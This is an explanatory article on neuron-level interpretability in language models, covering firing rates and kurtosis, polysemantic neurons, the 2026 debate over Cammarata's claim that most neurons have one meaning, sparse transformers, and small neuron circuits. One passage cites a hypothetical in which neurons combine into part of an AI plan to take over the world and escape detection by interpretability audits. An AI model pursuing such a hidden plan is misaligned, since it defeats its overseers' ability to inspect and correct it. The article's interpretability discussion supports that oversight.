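A word neuron and a topic neuron can have identical activation distributions but behave very differently over time. Suppose a word neuron fires on one token in 1,000, at random. A topic neuron is silent in 499 of every 500 documents and fires on a random half of the tokens in the other one. If each document has 1,000 tokens and all responses are equally strong, the two compare as follows:

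| | Word neuron | Topic neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens with a response | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Excess kurtosis | 995 | 995 |
| Documents with at least one response | 63% | 0.2% |
| Chance that the next token in the document also gets a response | 0.1% | 50% |
| Chance of no response in 1,000 documents | Practically 0 | 14% |

The last row implies that, when sampling text for topic neurons, the number and variety of documents matter more than the number of tokens. A thousand documents contain a million tokens, which is plenty for the word neuron, but on average only two of those documents are about the topic.

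Real neurons are less tidy than this example. Many of the neurons that Gurnee and colleagues found for programming languages stop firing inside comments, where programmers write notes in ordinary language. One neuron fires on the word "return" only in Go code, although many programming languages use the same word. Such a neuron can help later layers treat the same token differently depending on its context. Information about the wider context can reach a neuron only through attention, so *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons* (2025) breaks attention down to look for neurons of this kind.

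In *Training Dynamics of Contextual N-Grams in Language Models*, Quirke, Heindrich and colleagues (2023) showed how a document-level neuron can control responses to short phrases. In the 70-million-parameter Pythia model, they studied a neuron that separates German from English with an F1 score of 0.97. When they fixed it at its average value on English text, the loss on German rose by more than 10 percent. Part of the effect was direct, because the neuron's output weights favour common German tokens. The rest came through later layers, some of which recognise three-token German sequences only when the German neuron is active.

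Quirke and colleagues tested the second route by placing each sequence after 20 random common German tokens. Ablating the German neuron more than doubled the model's loss on these sequences. They had selected sequences for which the neuron mattered, so the result doesn't apply to German phrases in general. But the experiment shows how two moderately rare conditions can combine into a very rare one. If German makes up 1 percent of a sample and a sequence occurs once in 1,000 German tokens, a detector that fires only when both conditions are met will fire on one token in 100,000.

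In the same study, 229 neurons could separate German from English with an F1 score of at least 0.85 at some point in training. Most of them soon lost this ability, and ablating most of them had no noticeable effect on the loss. A probe can therefore find a neuron whose activation indicates the language well but matters little to the model's predictions.

### Position neurons, which fire often

Some neurons have an obvious meaning but are not dormant. Voita and colleagues measured how much knowing a token's position reduces uncertainty about whether a neuron is active, a quantity called mutual information. They used 2,048-token passages from Wikipedia, mathematics problems and code, and counted a neuron as positional if it scored above 0.05.

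In the second layer of the smallest OPT model, ten neurons switch on and off over alternating ranges of positions. The ranges are shifted slightly from neuron to neuron, so together they cover the whole passage. Other neurons are active at every position after a certain point. If that point is the middle of the passage, the neuron fires on half of all tokens, and its on-off pattern has an excess kurtosis of −2. A search limited to heavy-tailed neurons would miss it, even though it is among the easiest to interpret.

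The 0.05 cutoff favours these frequently active neurons. A neuron that fires only on the first five positions of every passage depends just as much on position, but its mutual information is only about 0.02. GPT-2 has many neurons with an even narrower positional context. Gurnee and colleagues found 105 that respond to the marker that opens a passage.

Position neurons may depend on how a model encodes position. OPT and GPT-2 add a learned vector for each position to the residual stream, while most current models use rotary encoding, which acts only inside the attention step. When Voita and colleagues trained a version of the smallest OPT model with no position encoding, it still developed position neurons, but none with alternating ranges. A search found no study from 2025 or 2026 that retests position neurons in current models.

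### How the contexts change with depth

Neurons in early layers tend to respond to surface features of the text, while those in later layers tend to respond to broader contexts or to what is likely to come next. The layer numbers below start at 0, and GPT2-medium has 24 layers.

| What the neuron responds to | Where most of them are | Model |
|---|---|---|
| A word or part of a word | Layers 0–1 | GPT2-medium |
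| Position in the passage | Layers 0–2 | GPT2-medium |
| The previous token | Layers 4–6 | GPT2-medium |
| Grammatical features | No particular depth | GPT2-medium |
| Language, programming language or type of document | Middle layers | Pythia |
| Signs that a particular kind of token comes next | Second half | GPT2-medium |

Neurons in the last row are easiest to recognise by their output weights, which raise or lower the probability of a set of related tokens, such as years. Those that lower the probability of years fire far more often when the next token is a year. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that these neurons fire when a year is plausible but not certain, and so reduce the model's confidence.

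To explain the early layers, Voita and colleagues suggest that a large model has enough neurons to devote some to many of the common words and short phrases, but that the more abstract concepts of later layers far outnumber the available neurons.

Newer studies place language neurons in later layers than the Pythia results do. *Language Arithmetics* (2025) found them mostly in the later layers of Llama-3.1, Mistral Nemo and Aya-Expanse, whereas work on older models had found them concentrated near the start and the end. *Decodable But Not Detachable* (2026) also found them mainly in the final layers of models trained to follow instructions. *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) found both language neurons and culture-specific neurons concentrated in the upper layers. On average, 56.7 percent of the culture neurons were not language neurons.

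Part of the disagreement may come from how researchers define a language neuron. Many recent studies use a measure called LAPE, which *Unveiling the Influence of Amplifying Language-Specific Neurons* (2025) describes. It starts with the share of each language's tokens on which a neuron fires, meaning its activation is above zero. It then rescales these shares to add up to 1 and calculates their entropy, which is low if one language dominates. A neuron that fires on 40 percent of French tokens and 1 percent of tokens in each of six other languages scores 0.62, while one that fires equally often in all seven scores 1.95. A neuron that fires on 0.4 percent of French tokens and 0.01 percent of the others would also score 0.62, but the method keeps only neurons that fire often in their own language, so it leaves out detectors of rare French words.

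The method also works less well for programming languages. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025) applied it to eleven of them and then switched off each language's neurons. For some languages, this did not raise the model's errors more on that language than on the others. C# and Java were among the hardest to separate, because the models represent them much like several other languages. Finding a neuron for Go in one Pythia model therefore does not show that every programming language has its own.

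## Does a heavy tail mean that a neuron has one meaning?

A neuron that detects one feature can have the same activation histogram as a neuron that detects five unrelated features. For example, one neuron might detect a single feature that occurs on one token in 1,000. Another might detect chess notation, football scores, a Portuguese suffix, the names of enzymes and the word "hymn", each of which occurs on one token in 5,000, with no two on the same token. If every response is equally strong, both neurons have a firing rate of 0.1 percent, an excess kurtosis of 995 and a skewness of about 32.

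In real text, the five features would sometimes coincide and produce a response of double strength. If they occur independently, this raises the excess kurtosis from 995 to 999. But the one-feature neuron would also have an excess kurtosis of 999 if it fired on 0.0996 percent of tokens, so we can't tell from the difference how many features there are. A neuron with fifty features, each on one token in 50,000, would have nearly the same excess kurtosis.

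A heavy tail on the positive side limits how much text a neuron responds to, but not how many kinds of text. A neuron that fires on one token in 1,000 can't respond to every comma, but it could respond to many different things if together they are rare enough.

Even several humps in a neuron's histogram don't show that it has more than one meaning. They may appear if the five features activate the neuron to different degrees, but they may also appear in neurons with one meaning, such as GPT-2's alphabet neurons, whose responses come in two strengths.

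### What the strongest examples leave out

To tell such neurons apart, a researcher has to read the text that activates them, and usually starts with the strongest examples. This works well if all five features produce equally strong responses, because the chance that 20 examples include none for a particular feature is then about 1 percent.

Reading only a neuron's strongest activations works badly if one feature produces stronger responses than the others. Suppose a neuron responds to five features. Chess notation raises its activation to 10 on average and the other four raise it to 7, with Gaussian noise that has a standard deviation of 1. Each feature occurs 2,000 times in 10 million tokens. The 20 strongest activations are all above about 12.3, and the chance that any of them comes from a feature other than chess is about one in 2,500. A researcher who read those 20 examples would conclude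 that this is a chess neuron.

How much of the neuron's activity concerns chess depends on how the researcher weighs the responses:

| Measure | Share due to chess |
|---|---|
| 20 strongest examples | 100% |
| Sum of fourth powers of the responses | 50% |
| Sum of squares of the responses | 34% |
| Sum of the responses | 26% |
| Number of responses above 5 | 20% |

The sum of the neuron's responses determines how much of its output column the layer adds to the residual stream over the whole sample, and about three-quarters of that total is unrelated to chess. Kurtosis depends on fourth powers, so it gives extreme activations heavy weight and shares some of the bias that comes from reading only the strongest examples. A researcher who picks neurons by kurtosis and then reads only their strongest examples relies on the same small part of the activation range in both steps.

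Reading more text doesn't help if the researcher still looks only at the top 20. With a billion tokens, the twentieth-strongest activation would be about 13.7, even further above the activations that the other features produce. The choice of text also matters. In a collection of sports journalism without any chess, the strongest examples would all be football scores. Two researchers with different collections could each conclude that the neuron has one meaning but disagree about what it is.

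Shabalin and Piotrowski compared neurons in layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B with the features of transcoders, which are separately trained networks that imitate an MLP layer using a larger set of rarely active units. Their test, called a sort eval, measures how easily one unit's activating examples can be told apart from those of other units. Neurons scored about as well as transcoder features on the strongest activations, but noticeably worse when the examples came from the whole range of activations. Shabalin and Piotrowski report that a neuron's broader activations form several clusters, each of which is coherent.

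Many transcoder features are close copies of single neurons, with nearly the same input and output weights. In layer 22, the typical copy fires only about a third as often as its neuron, as one would expect if the copy fires in only some of the contexts where the neuron does.

One of their case studies shows what the remaining activations can contain. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three neurons in layer 22 are involved, and none of them is specific to red. The transcoder has features for red that combine two to four neurons each. The tokens on which both a neuron and a red feature are active form a cluster clearly separate from the neuron's other responses. So at least some neurons have several meanings, and other neurons are needed to determine which one applies.

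Two-word phrases give a more extreme example. For each of 1,500 phrases, Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for the neuron that best detected it. These neurons had an average AUC of 0.988, so text with the phrase almost always activated the neuron more than text without it. Yet the phrase almost never appeared where the neuron activated most strongly. For transcoder features, it did in 75.6 percent of cases. The neurons probably respond moderately to these phrases and more strongly to something else.

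A neuron's strongest example matched the phrase more often in Gemma 4 26B A4B, 20.1 percent of the time. This mixture-of-experts model has many more neurons but uses only some of them on each token. The result fits the idea that neurons become more specific when a model has more of them, although the two models differ in many other ways.

*NeuronScope* (2026) allows for neurons with several meanings. It treats the texts that strongly activate a neuron as a mixture of K groups, each with its own concept, and uses several language model agents to write a separate explanation for each group. A neuron with one meaning has K = 1. This is better than forcing one description on every neuron, but the method still begins with high activations, so it could miss the football scores in the example above. K also depends on how finely one divides the texts, so OPT's neuron for "he", "him" and "himself"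 could count as having one meaning or three.

### The case for one main job

On 15 October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability startup Goodfire, published the essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He argues that most neurons in large language models have one central meaning and that researchers, including him, had misread the evidence to the contrary. Cammarata co-wrote the 2020 work that made polysemantic neurons well known, and he later started OpenAI's project to explain neurons automatically.

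Cammarata's best-known example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image classifier. It responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and for years researchers cited it as proof that networks pack unrelated concepts together. Cammarata now says that it detects V shapes. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that the neuron also fires for pool tables, but not for a Dobermann's face or a snail's shell. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* adds that it responds to V-shaped flames, and that rounded shapes push its activation in the opposite direction.

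The flames and the Dobermann make this a much stronger argument than a clever label would be, because "V shapes" correctly predicts the neuron's response to flames and "cats and cars" does not. The essay advises describing difficult neurons without listing groups of nouns. Cammarata says he found more than a hundred other neurons in InceptionV1 that detect a pose shared by cars, dogs and other objects, which nobody had noticed before.

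Some neurons in language models have meanings that are harder to unite under one description. Cammarata explains these by what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron develops new meanings from its original one, and then further meanings from those. One neuron detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". A researcher who saw only "iy" and "do it yourself", without the step that connects them, would think them unrelated.

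Another neuron, in a frontier language model, fired mostly on "pr" but also on some Bengali text and on web addresses in Base64, which encodes data as letters and digits. Cammarata expected these inputs to be unrelated. According to the newsletter thezvi, which quotes the essay, he found words with "pr" in the addresses when he decoded them, and the Bengali was also related to "pr". People are poor judges of whether these inputs are related, because the model evidently processes Base64 more easily than they do.

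Recursive generalization and superposition both predict that a neuron will respond to several features. Under superposition, these features can be unrelated, whereas under recursive generalization they share a neuron because the network treats them as similar. The essay accepts that poor tools, poor explanations and flawed training can also make neurons look polysemantic, but it gives superposition little or no role.

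If Cammarata is right about the neurons, that bears fairly directly on superposition. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, notes in a glossary that *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* quotes that superposition among neurons implies polysemantic neurons, so finding that nearly all neurons have only one meaning would be strong evidence against it. The finding would need to hold over the whole range of activations, because a neuron with one meaning at the top of its range could still carry overlapping features lower down.

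The evidence for language models comes from what the essay calls a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open Chinese model with 32 billion parameters. It counts poles, not whole neurons, and estimates that:

- about 90 percent have one main job, often with small related offshoots;
- about 7 percent have two related jobs;
- 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood.

Cammarata reports similar results for larger models, including Kimi K3, and for both ordinary and mixture-of-experts designs. He also says that bigger models learn narrower neurons. One neuron he describes responds to a sense of righteousness when a bargain turns out to work better than the expensive alternative. If neurons are generally this specific, we should expect very low firing rates and heavy tails. But the quoted part of the audit doesn't include firing rates or kurtosis, so we can't tell from it whether the 90 percent are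 heavy-tailed or whether the others are.

### Why 2 percent and 90 percent are not comparable

In 2023, Cammarata's project at OpenAI managed to interpret only 1.7 percent of the neurons in GPT-2 XL, or about 5,200 out of 307,200. News reports have put this figure next to the new one of 90 percent. thezvi warns that this is not an apples-to-apples comparison, and the details bear this out:

| | OpenAI, 2023 | Cammarata, 2026 | Cammarata, 2026 |
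|---|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-2 XL | GPT-2 XL | Qwen3-32B |
| Unit | Neuron | Neuron | Pole |
| Criterion | The project could interpret it | One main meaning | One main job, often with related offshoots |
| Result | 1.7% | About 70% | About 90% |

The middle column is the most useful because the network, GPT-2 XL, is the same as in 2023. Cammarata re-examined it with current AI tools and judged that about 70 percent of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning. The rise from 1.7 to 70 percent must therefore come entirely from better tools and a different criterion. Sampling error explains almost none of it, since a sample of 500 gives a 95 percent confidence interval of about 66 to 74 percent. The uncertainty is in the judgments themselves, so a larger sample wouldn't reduce it.

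The old criterion makes its figure too low as an estimate of how many neurons have one meaning. The 98.3 percent of neurons that OpenAI's project couldn't interpret in 2023 may have included many with one meaning that the tools of the time couldn't identify. The new figure may be too high, because "one main meaning" allows for other meanings. The chess neuron in the earlier example would pass if the judge relied on its strongest examples, but fail if the judge counted responses.

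Counting poles instead of neurons also makes a large difference, because the two poles of a neuron in a gated model such as Qwen3-32B can respond to almost unrelated inputs. If each pole has one job and the two jobs are unrelated, the neuron as a whole has two meanings. So 90 percent of poles could in principle have one main job even if no neuron had a single meaning across its whole range. Cammarata's choice to count poles is reasonable, since the pole is the more sensible unit for these models, but the audit does not show that 90 percent of neurons have one meaning.

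GPT-2 has no gates, so one of its neurons is roughly equivalent to one pole. This makes the figures of 70 and 90 percent closer to comparable. The difference between them could mean that larger, newer models have cleaner neurons, as Cammarata believes, or it could come from differences in how he judged the two models.

### Objections and replies

Researchers disagreed about the essay. According to IBTimes UK, Nanda called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He objected that the essay defines a single-meaning neuron too loosely, and that several of its examples still look polysemantic to him.

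According to the essay, a neuron with two or three meanings should count as one neuron with a few grouped meanings, because the network treats them as similar. This is reasonable for "pr" and its Base64 equivalent, where anyone can check the connection. It is less convincing for "iy" and "do it yourself". That neuron's history explains how it came to have both meanings, but someone who wants to predict when it will fire still needs to know both.

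There is also a risk of finding connections that aren't there, because a resourceful person or a capable language model can usually think of something that any five topics share. One safeguard would be to write the description first and then use it to predict the neuron's activations on new text, including examples from the middle of the range as well as the top. The V-shape account did well on new images. A fair test of the 90 percent figure would repeat this procedure on a random sample of poles in Qwen3-32B, and would include descriptions written for other neurons to measure how often a vague description passes by luck.

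In another, weaker test of the essay's view, only a few percent of neurons in GPT-2 models were universal. If features share a neuron because they are naturally similar, one might expect most neurons to be universal. This result counts somewhat against the view, but not decisively, because there may be many equally natural ways to divide language among neurons, and the models were small.

Nanda also worries, Hindustan Times reports, that a researcher may correctly identify part of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee that nothing is missing. In his example, a neuron for pointed objects combines with one for socks to form part of a plan to take over the world. An accurate description of the first neuron could fail to reveal this. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) tests neurons in small groups, which is a better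 way to catch such effects.

Cammarata in effect replies that understanding some neurons helps researchers understand others, because each explanation has to fit those around it. It may therefore be easier to understand a whole network than to search it for one fuzzy concept such as deception. He also hopes that this approach might be most of what interpretability needs, but labels that stronger claim highly speculative. Even by his own figures, 2 to 4 percent of poles would remain unexplained, or 20,000 to 40,000 in a model with a million poles.

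*Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* supports the concern about completeness. It compared the most important neurons in AlexNet, an early image classifier, with the network's principal components, which are the directions that account for most of the variance in its activations. The components gave a more complete account of what the network did, and participants in a user study found them easier to interpret. AlexNet is far smaller than the models Cammarata has in mind, so this result doesn't refute his claim.

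Dean Ball's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, published in Hyperdimensional, is sympathetic but cautious. It points out that Cammarata may be wrong, or may be right about the finding but wrong about its significance. The essay presents its central claim as a working hypothesis, and its technical companion paper had not appeared at the time of the press reports. Until outside researchers can repeat the audit with a published criterion, the 90 percent estimate is best treated as an informed guess.

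A neuron with several unrelated meanings may still be a useful unit to study. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) tested whether individual units are better than arbitrary mixtures. Their units were coordinates of the residual stream in twelve language models, not MLP neurons. For each coordinate in one model, they found the most similar coordinate in another, then measured how well the two correlated on held-out sentences. They repeated this after randomly rotating one model's coordinates, which preserves the distances between sentences but turns each coordinate into a mixture of the original ones.

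Rotation lowered the average correlation from 0.27 to 0.25. The drop is small, but it occurred in all twelve pairs of models. Rotation also weakened the match between single coordinates and brain recordings of people reading the same sentences, by about 17 percent in one experiment and 27 percent in another. The best rotation the researchers found did better than the original coordinates, so the original coordinates are not ideal units either. de Varda and colleagues conclude that a unit can respond to several things and still have preferences that a random mixture of units would lack. The effect might be larger for MLP neurons, because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, but the researchers did not test them in this experiment.

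### A model with sparsity built in

In ordinary models, it is hard to tell whether rare firing causes neurons to have one meaning, because nobody controls how often the neurons fire. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, controlled this in small five-layer language models they trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-4. Each MLP layer in the main model has 8,192 neurons, and on every token the layer keeps the eight largest activations and sets the rest to zero.

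The average neuron therefore fires on 8 out of 8,192 tokens, or about 0.1 percent. An on-off neuron with that firing rate has an excess kurtosis of about 1,019. This makes the model almost a controlled version of the example at the start of this section, in which a neuron with such a heavy tail could have one meaning or five.

The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini the passages that most strongly activated a neuron and asked for a description of the neuron. GPT-4o-mini then used only that description to judge whether each of 20 new passages, ten of which activated the neuron, would activate it. The AutoInterp score is the average accuracy over 100 randomly chosen neurons, and random guessing would score 0.5.

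| Model | Neurons per layer | AutoInterp score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, 8 active neurons | 8,192 | 0.866 | 0.82–0.91 |
| Ordinary, same width | 8,192 | 0.667 | 0.61–0.72 |
| Ordinary, same loss | 1,024 | 0.605 | 0.55–0.65 |
| Ordinary, narrowest | 256 | 0.565 | 0.51–0.61 |

The model with a limit on active neurons and the ordinary model of the same width saw the same training data in the same order, so the rise in score from 0.667 to 0.866 comes from the limit. Increasing the number of neurons from 256 to 8,192 without the limit raised the score by only about 0.10.

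A high AutoInterp score doesn't prove that a neuron has one meaning, however. The test measures whether a short description predicts when the neuron fires, and a list of unrelated meanings can do that as well as a single concept. For the neuron with five equally strong, unrelated features, a description that mentions only one feature would let GPT-4o-mini recognise about two of the ten activating passages and correctly reject the ten non-activating ones, for a score of 0.60. A description that lists all five would score 1.

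The sampling also favours strong responses, because an activating passage's chance of selection was proportional to its activation. For the uneven chess neuron, about 26 percent of the activating passages selected would involve chess, compared with 20 percent if all had an equal chance. This bias is mild, and the method is far better than testing only on the strongest examples.

Korznikov and colleagues provide more direct evidence. They examined 20 randomly chosen neurons by hand, using examples from several levels of activation, and found that each responded to a specific concept, such as verbs of planning, loud noises or the moral at the end of a story. With a sample this small, however, up to about 14 percent of all the neurons could still have several meanings.

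Two features of the design limit what it can show about ordinary models. First, keeping only the eight largest activations removes most of the weak responses, and Shabalin and Piotrowski found that neurons were harder to interpret in that range. The limit may have made neurons more specialised, or it may have removed the activity that made them look unspecialised. Korznikov and colleagues mention that an earlier attempt to make neurons less active could hide polysemantic neurons instead of eliminating them. Second, children's stories contain far fewer topics than general text, so a layer of 8,192 neurons has less to represent.

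The experiment compares whole models, so it doesn't show that the neurons with the heaviest tails in an ordinary model have the clearest meanings. Testing that would require comparing each neuron's kurtosis with its interpretability score.

In a second experiment, the researchers forced neurons to take on several meanings by training an ordinary layer of 1,024 neurons to reproduce the output of one of the sparse layers, with eight times as many. The smaller layer imitated it fairly closely, with a normalised error of about 8 percent. Each neuron in the smaller layer took 80 percent of its activity from roughly 150 neurons in the sparse layer. One neuron in the smaller layer combined body parts after the word "own"; verbs after "they"; the words "again" or "in" after "together"; and expressions of time after "upon".

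This shows that compression can produce polysemantic neurons, as *Toy Models of Superposition* argued from much simpler networks. But the small layer's only task was to copy a wider one, so polysemantic neurons in ordinary language models may arise differently. Features that often occurred together were more likely to share neurons than features that rarely did, which gives some support to Cammarata because it suggests the grouping was not arbitrary. If the layer had grouped features only to avoid interference, one would expect the opposite.

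The compressed layer also suggests when a heavy tail indicates how many meanings a neuron has. If a neuron added up 150 independent on-off features with equal weight, each active on 0.1 percent of tokens, its excess kurtosis would be about 7 instead of 1,019, so a very heavy tail would rule out that kind of mixture. But with five such features it would still be about 204, so a neuron with a few unrelated meanings would remain strongly leptokurtic.

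## Do the rare activations carry a neuron's effect on the output?

A neuron can fire strongly and still barely change the model's prediction, because its activation reaches the rest of the network only through its output column. The effect is small if that column has a small norm or points in a direction that later layers don't use.

A common estimate of a neuron's effect on one token therefore multiplies its activation, h, by the gradient, which is the rate at which the prediction changes as h changes:

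estimated effect = |h × ∂ log p / ∂h|

Here p is the probability of the model's top next token. Researchers call such scores attributions. A neuron with an activation of 8 and a gradient of 0.001 scores 0.008, and one with an activation of 0.5 and a gradient of 0.4 scores 0.2, which is 25 times as much.

How much of a neuron's effect comes from its rare activations also depends on its activity on other tokens. Replacing an activation with the neuron's mean changes the residual stream in proportion to the activation's distance from that mean. Suppose the values given earlier for the noisy neuron, which responds at ten standard deviations on one token in 1,000, are its activations. The responses account for 9 percent of its variance but only 1.2 percent of its average distance from the mean. If a given change in activation had the same effect on every token, almost 99 percent of the effect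 of ablation would come from tokens without the neuron's feature. The rare activations account for most of the effect only if the neuron is nearly inactive on other tokens, or if later layers are much more sensitive to it when it responds.

### Removing small activations

Gated models have almost no activations that are exactly zero, so *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues, 2025) measures how many activations can be set to zero before performance falls. On each token, the method keeps just enough of a layer's largest activations, by absolute value, to reach a chosen share of the layer's total absolute value, and sets the rest to zero. If the activations are 8, −1, 0.5, 0.3 and −0.2 and the share is 90 percent, it keeps the first two and sets the other three, or 60 percent, to zero.

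They applied the rule to every layer at once and tested the models on nine question-answering and text-completion tasks. Their main measure, critical sparsity, is the highest percentage of activations they could remove while keeping at least 99 percent of the original accuracy. The last column of the table shows the percentage of activations remaining multiplied by the width of a layer.

| Model | Neurons per layer | Critical sparsity | Activations kept per layer |
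|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 6,912 | 50.2% | about 3,400 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 10,240 | 58.6% | about 4,200 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 15,360 | 69.5% | about 4,700 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 21,504 | 74.1% | about 5,600 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 8,192 | 44.4% | about 4,600 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 8,192 | 49.6% | about 4,100 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14,336 | 51.9% | about 6,900 |

Larger models generally tolerate the removal of a larger share of their activations. The trend is less regular in Qwen2.5, where critical sparsity is 71.2 percent for the 3-billion-parameter model but 61.0 percent for the 7-billion-parameter one. Szatkowski and colleagues suggest this is partly because width and depth don't grow evenly across the Qwen models. But the number of activations a layer needs doesn't shrink with model size. In Gemma 3, it rises from about 3,400 to 5,600 because the layers widen faster than the share of activations they need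 falls.

These results don't show that a few strong activations produce most of a layer's output. Even in a layer with perfectly Gaussian activations, the half with the smallest magnitudes would contribute only 7 percent of the sum of squares, and the same share of the layer's squared output if the output columns have equal lengths and are roughly perpendicular. Removing half of the activations might therefore do little harm even without heavy tails. Removing 74 percent, as in the largest Gemma model, would eliminate about 26 percent of a Gaussian layer's sum of squares, so the activations in that model are probably more concentrated than Gaussian ones. But gating can concentrate activations without any neuron specialising.

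The rule also compares different neurons on the same token, so it concerns population sparseness. It would always keep a neuron with large activations on every token and always discard one with a small range, even on the rare tokens where that neuron's activation is unusually high for it. Because the rule ignores output weights, it can also discard a small activation that has a large effect. Szatkowski and colleagues describe their figures as a lower bound, since a method tailored to each layer might remove more.

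Ranking neurons by their gate values alone works less well, lowering critical sparsity in Llama 3.1 8B from 51.9 to 28.0 percent. One likely reason is that a neuron with a large gate value still outputs almost nothing when its linear value is near zero. Critical sparsity also varies between tasks and with later training. Instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.1 8B reach 84.1 and 62.0 percent, but instruction tuning lowers the figure for Qwen2.5 3B to 59.8 percent.

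### A circuit for subject–verb agreement

Arora and colleagues looked for the neurons that matter for a particular prediction by searching for a circuit, a small part of the network that can do a task largely by itself. Their main test used pairs of sentence openings, such as "The parents" and "The parent", and measured how much more likely Llama 3.1 8B was to continue with "are" than with "is". They chose neurons using 300 pairs for each of four sentence patterns and tested the resulting circuit on 40 new pairs.

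They scored each neuron by attribution, kept the highest-scoring ones and replaced the activations of the rest with their averages. The first of two measures asks how much of the model's preference survives:

faithfulness = (circuit's score − score with everything ablated) / (full model's score − score with everything ablated)

For the second measure, completeness, they ablated the circuit and left the rest of the network intact. The ideal circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, which means that the circuit can perform the whole task by itself and the rest of the network can't perform any of it without the circuit.

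In earlier comparisons, neurons appeared far less efficient than SAE features, but those comparisons used the entries of the MLP's output vector in place of neurons. Each entry mixes contributions from every neuron in the layer. When Arora and colleagues used the neurons' own activations, the circuits became about 100 times smaller. A different attribution method closed the remaining gap with SAE features.

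The usual method, integrated gradients, changes a neuron's activation step by step from its value on one sentence to its value on the other, and averages the gradient along the way. Arora and colleagues took ten steps, each requiring a separate pass back through the network. The replacement, RelP, needs only one pass. It treats the network as linear around the given sentence by holding the attention pattern, the divisor in each normalisation step and the sigmoid inside Swish fixed at their values for that sentence.

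RelP also halves the gradient wherever the network multiplies two values. Suppose a gate is 3 and a linear value is 2, so their product is 6. The gradient is 2 for the gate and 3 for the linear value, so multiplying each value by its gradient gives 6 twice, for a total of 12. Halving the gradients brings the total back to 6, so the total credit stays the same as it passes back through the layers.

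With RelP, a circuit of about 200 neurons had nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, roughly matching a circuit of the same number of SAE features. The full model has 458,752 neurons. This count of 200 includes a neuron once for each position in the sentence where it matters, so the circuit may contain fewer than 200 different neurons. Neurons also kept their advantage over the MLP's output vector when Arora and colleagues chose the circuit without using the paired sentences.

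This is strong evidence that a few neurons can control a specific choice, but weaker evidence about everything else the model does with these sentences. A neuron that is equally active on "The parents" and "The parent" scores zero in the paired version, however strongly it fires, and replacing its activation with its average leaves its usual contribution in place. The test also doesn't measure how often neurons fire, and a neuron that distinguishes plural from singular subjects could respond in a very common context.

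A second experiment involves narrower contexts. Arora and colleagues asked an instruction-tuned version of the model to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. After excluding 12 neurons by hand, they found 257 with high attributions and chose 23 whose automatically generated descriptions fitted the task. These formed six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital". Rescaling a group's activations changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. For example, when the researchers weakened the "Texas" group, the model named the capital of a different state.

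A single neuron in layer 23 had a large effect on the output when it responded strongly in a narrow context. It was described as responding to the word "is" in statements about state capitals, and its activation there is negative. In most of 50 questions about state capitals, rescaling that activation to between zero and twice its normal value could switch the model's top answer from the capital to the state.

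### Six neurons for the word "an"

Arora and colleagues chose the tasks in advance, whereas *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* reports a search without preselected tasks, also in Llama 3.1 8B. For each of ten million passages, the researchers computed attributions at the last token and kept the top five neurons in each layer. They linked neurons that appeared together more often than expected by chance and used a clustering algorithm to divide the resulting graph into communities.

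They then tested each community on new passages with three ablations, all at the last token and within some or all of the layers that the community spans:

- Removing the community must change the prediction substantially.
- Removing all the layers' neurons must also change it substantially.
- Keeping only the community must leave the prediction nearly unchanged.

In the last two tests, they also kept a few "always on" neurons, which have high attributions on passages of all kinds.

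They measured changes with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical. If the model had been certain of one word, a divergence of 0.053 would mean its probability had fallen to 95 percent, and 4.99 would mean it had fallen to 0.7 percent.

One community has six neurons, spread over six layers, that raise the probability of words beginning with a vowel sound after "an". Without them, "Diagnostic services play an" continues with "crucial" instead of "essential". On 8,000 randomly chosen passages ending in "an", the median results were:

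| Intervention in the six layers | Median KL divergence |
|---|---|
| Remove the six neurons | 4.99 |
| Remove everything except four "always on" neurons | 3.15 |
| Keep only the six and the four "always on" neurons | 0.053 |

At this position, ten of the 86,016 neurons in the six layers can stand in for all the rest. Removing six randomly chosen neurons usually changed almost nothing. Removing only the six community members did more damage than removing nearly all the neurons in the six layers, perhaps because the neurons left behind push the output toward words such as "crucial" when nothing counteracts them.

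The community is also specific. Of the 20,339 passages on which it passed all three tests, 99.7 percent end in the article "an". But this figure shows where the six neurons jointly affect the prediction, not where each one fires. Any of them could respond strongly in other contexts without affecting the prediction there.

Most predictions don't have such a compact explanation. With communities of up to 128 neurons, at least one layer's contribution passed the three tests on 10.3 percent of new passages, at least four layers' contributions passed on 8.7 percent, and at least twelve layers' on 3.3 percent. Communities whose neurons had been shuffled still explained at least one layer on about 3 percent of passages. Some of them may pass because one neuron is decisive by itself. The remaining 90 percent of passages don't necessarily depend on widespread activity, since the search looked only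 at the last token and could have missed many groups.

A smaller run tested directly whether strong firing identifies the neurons that matter. The researchers repeated the search with different scores for choosing the top five neurons in each layer:

| Score | Passages explained |
|---|---|
| Activation × gradient | 9.94% |
| Standardised activation × gradient | 9.04% |
| Gradient alone | 6.31% |
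| Activation alone | 2.72% |
| Activation × length of output column | 2.74% |
| Standardised activation alone | 2.53% |
| Shuffled communities | 2.91% |

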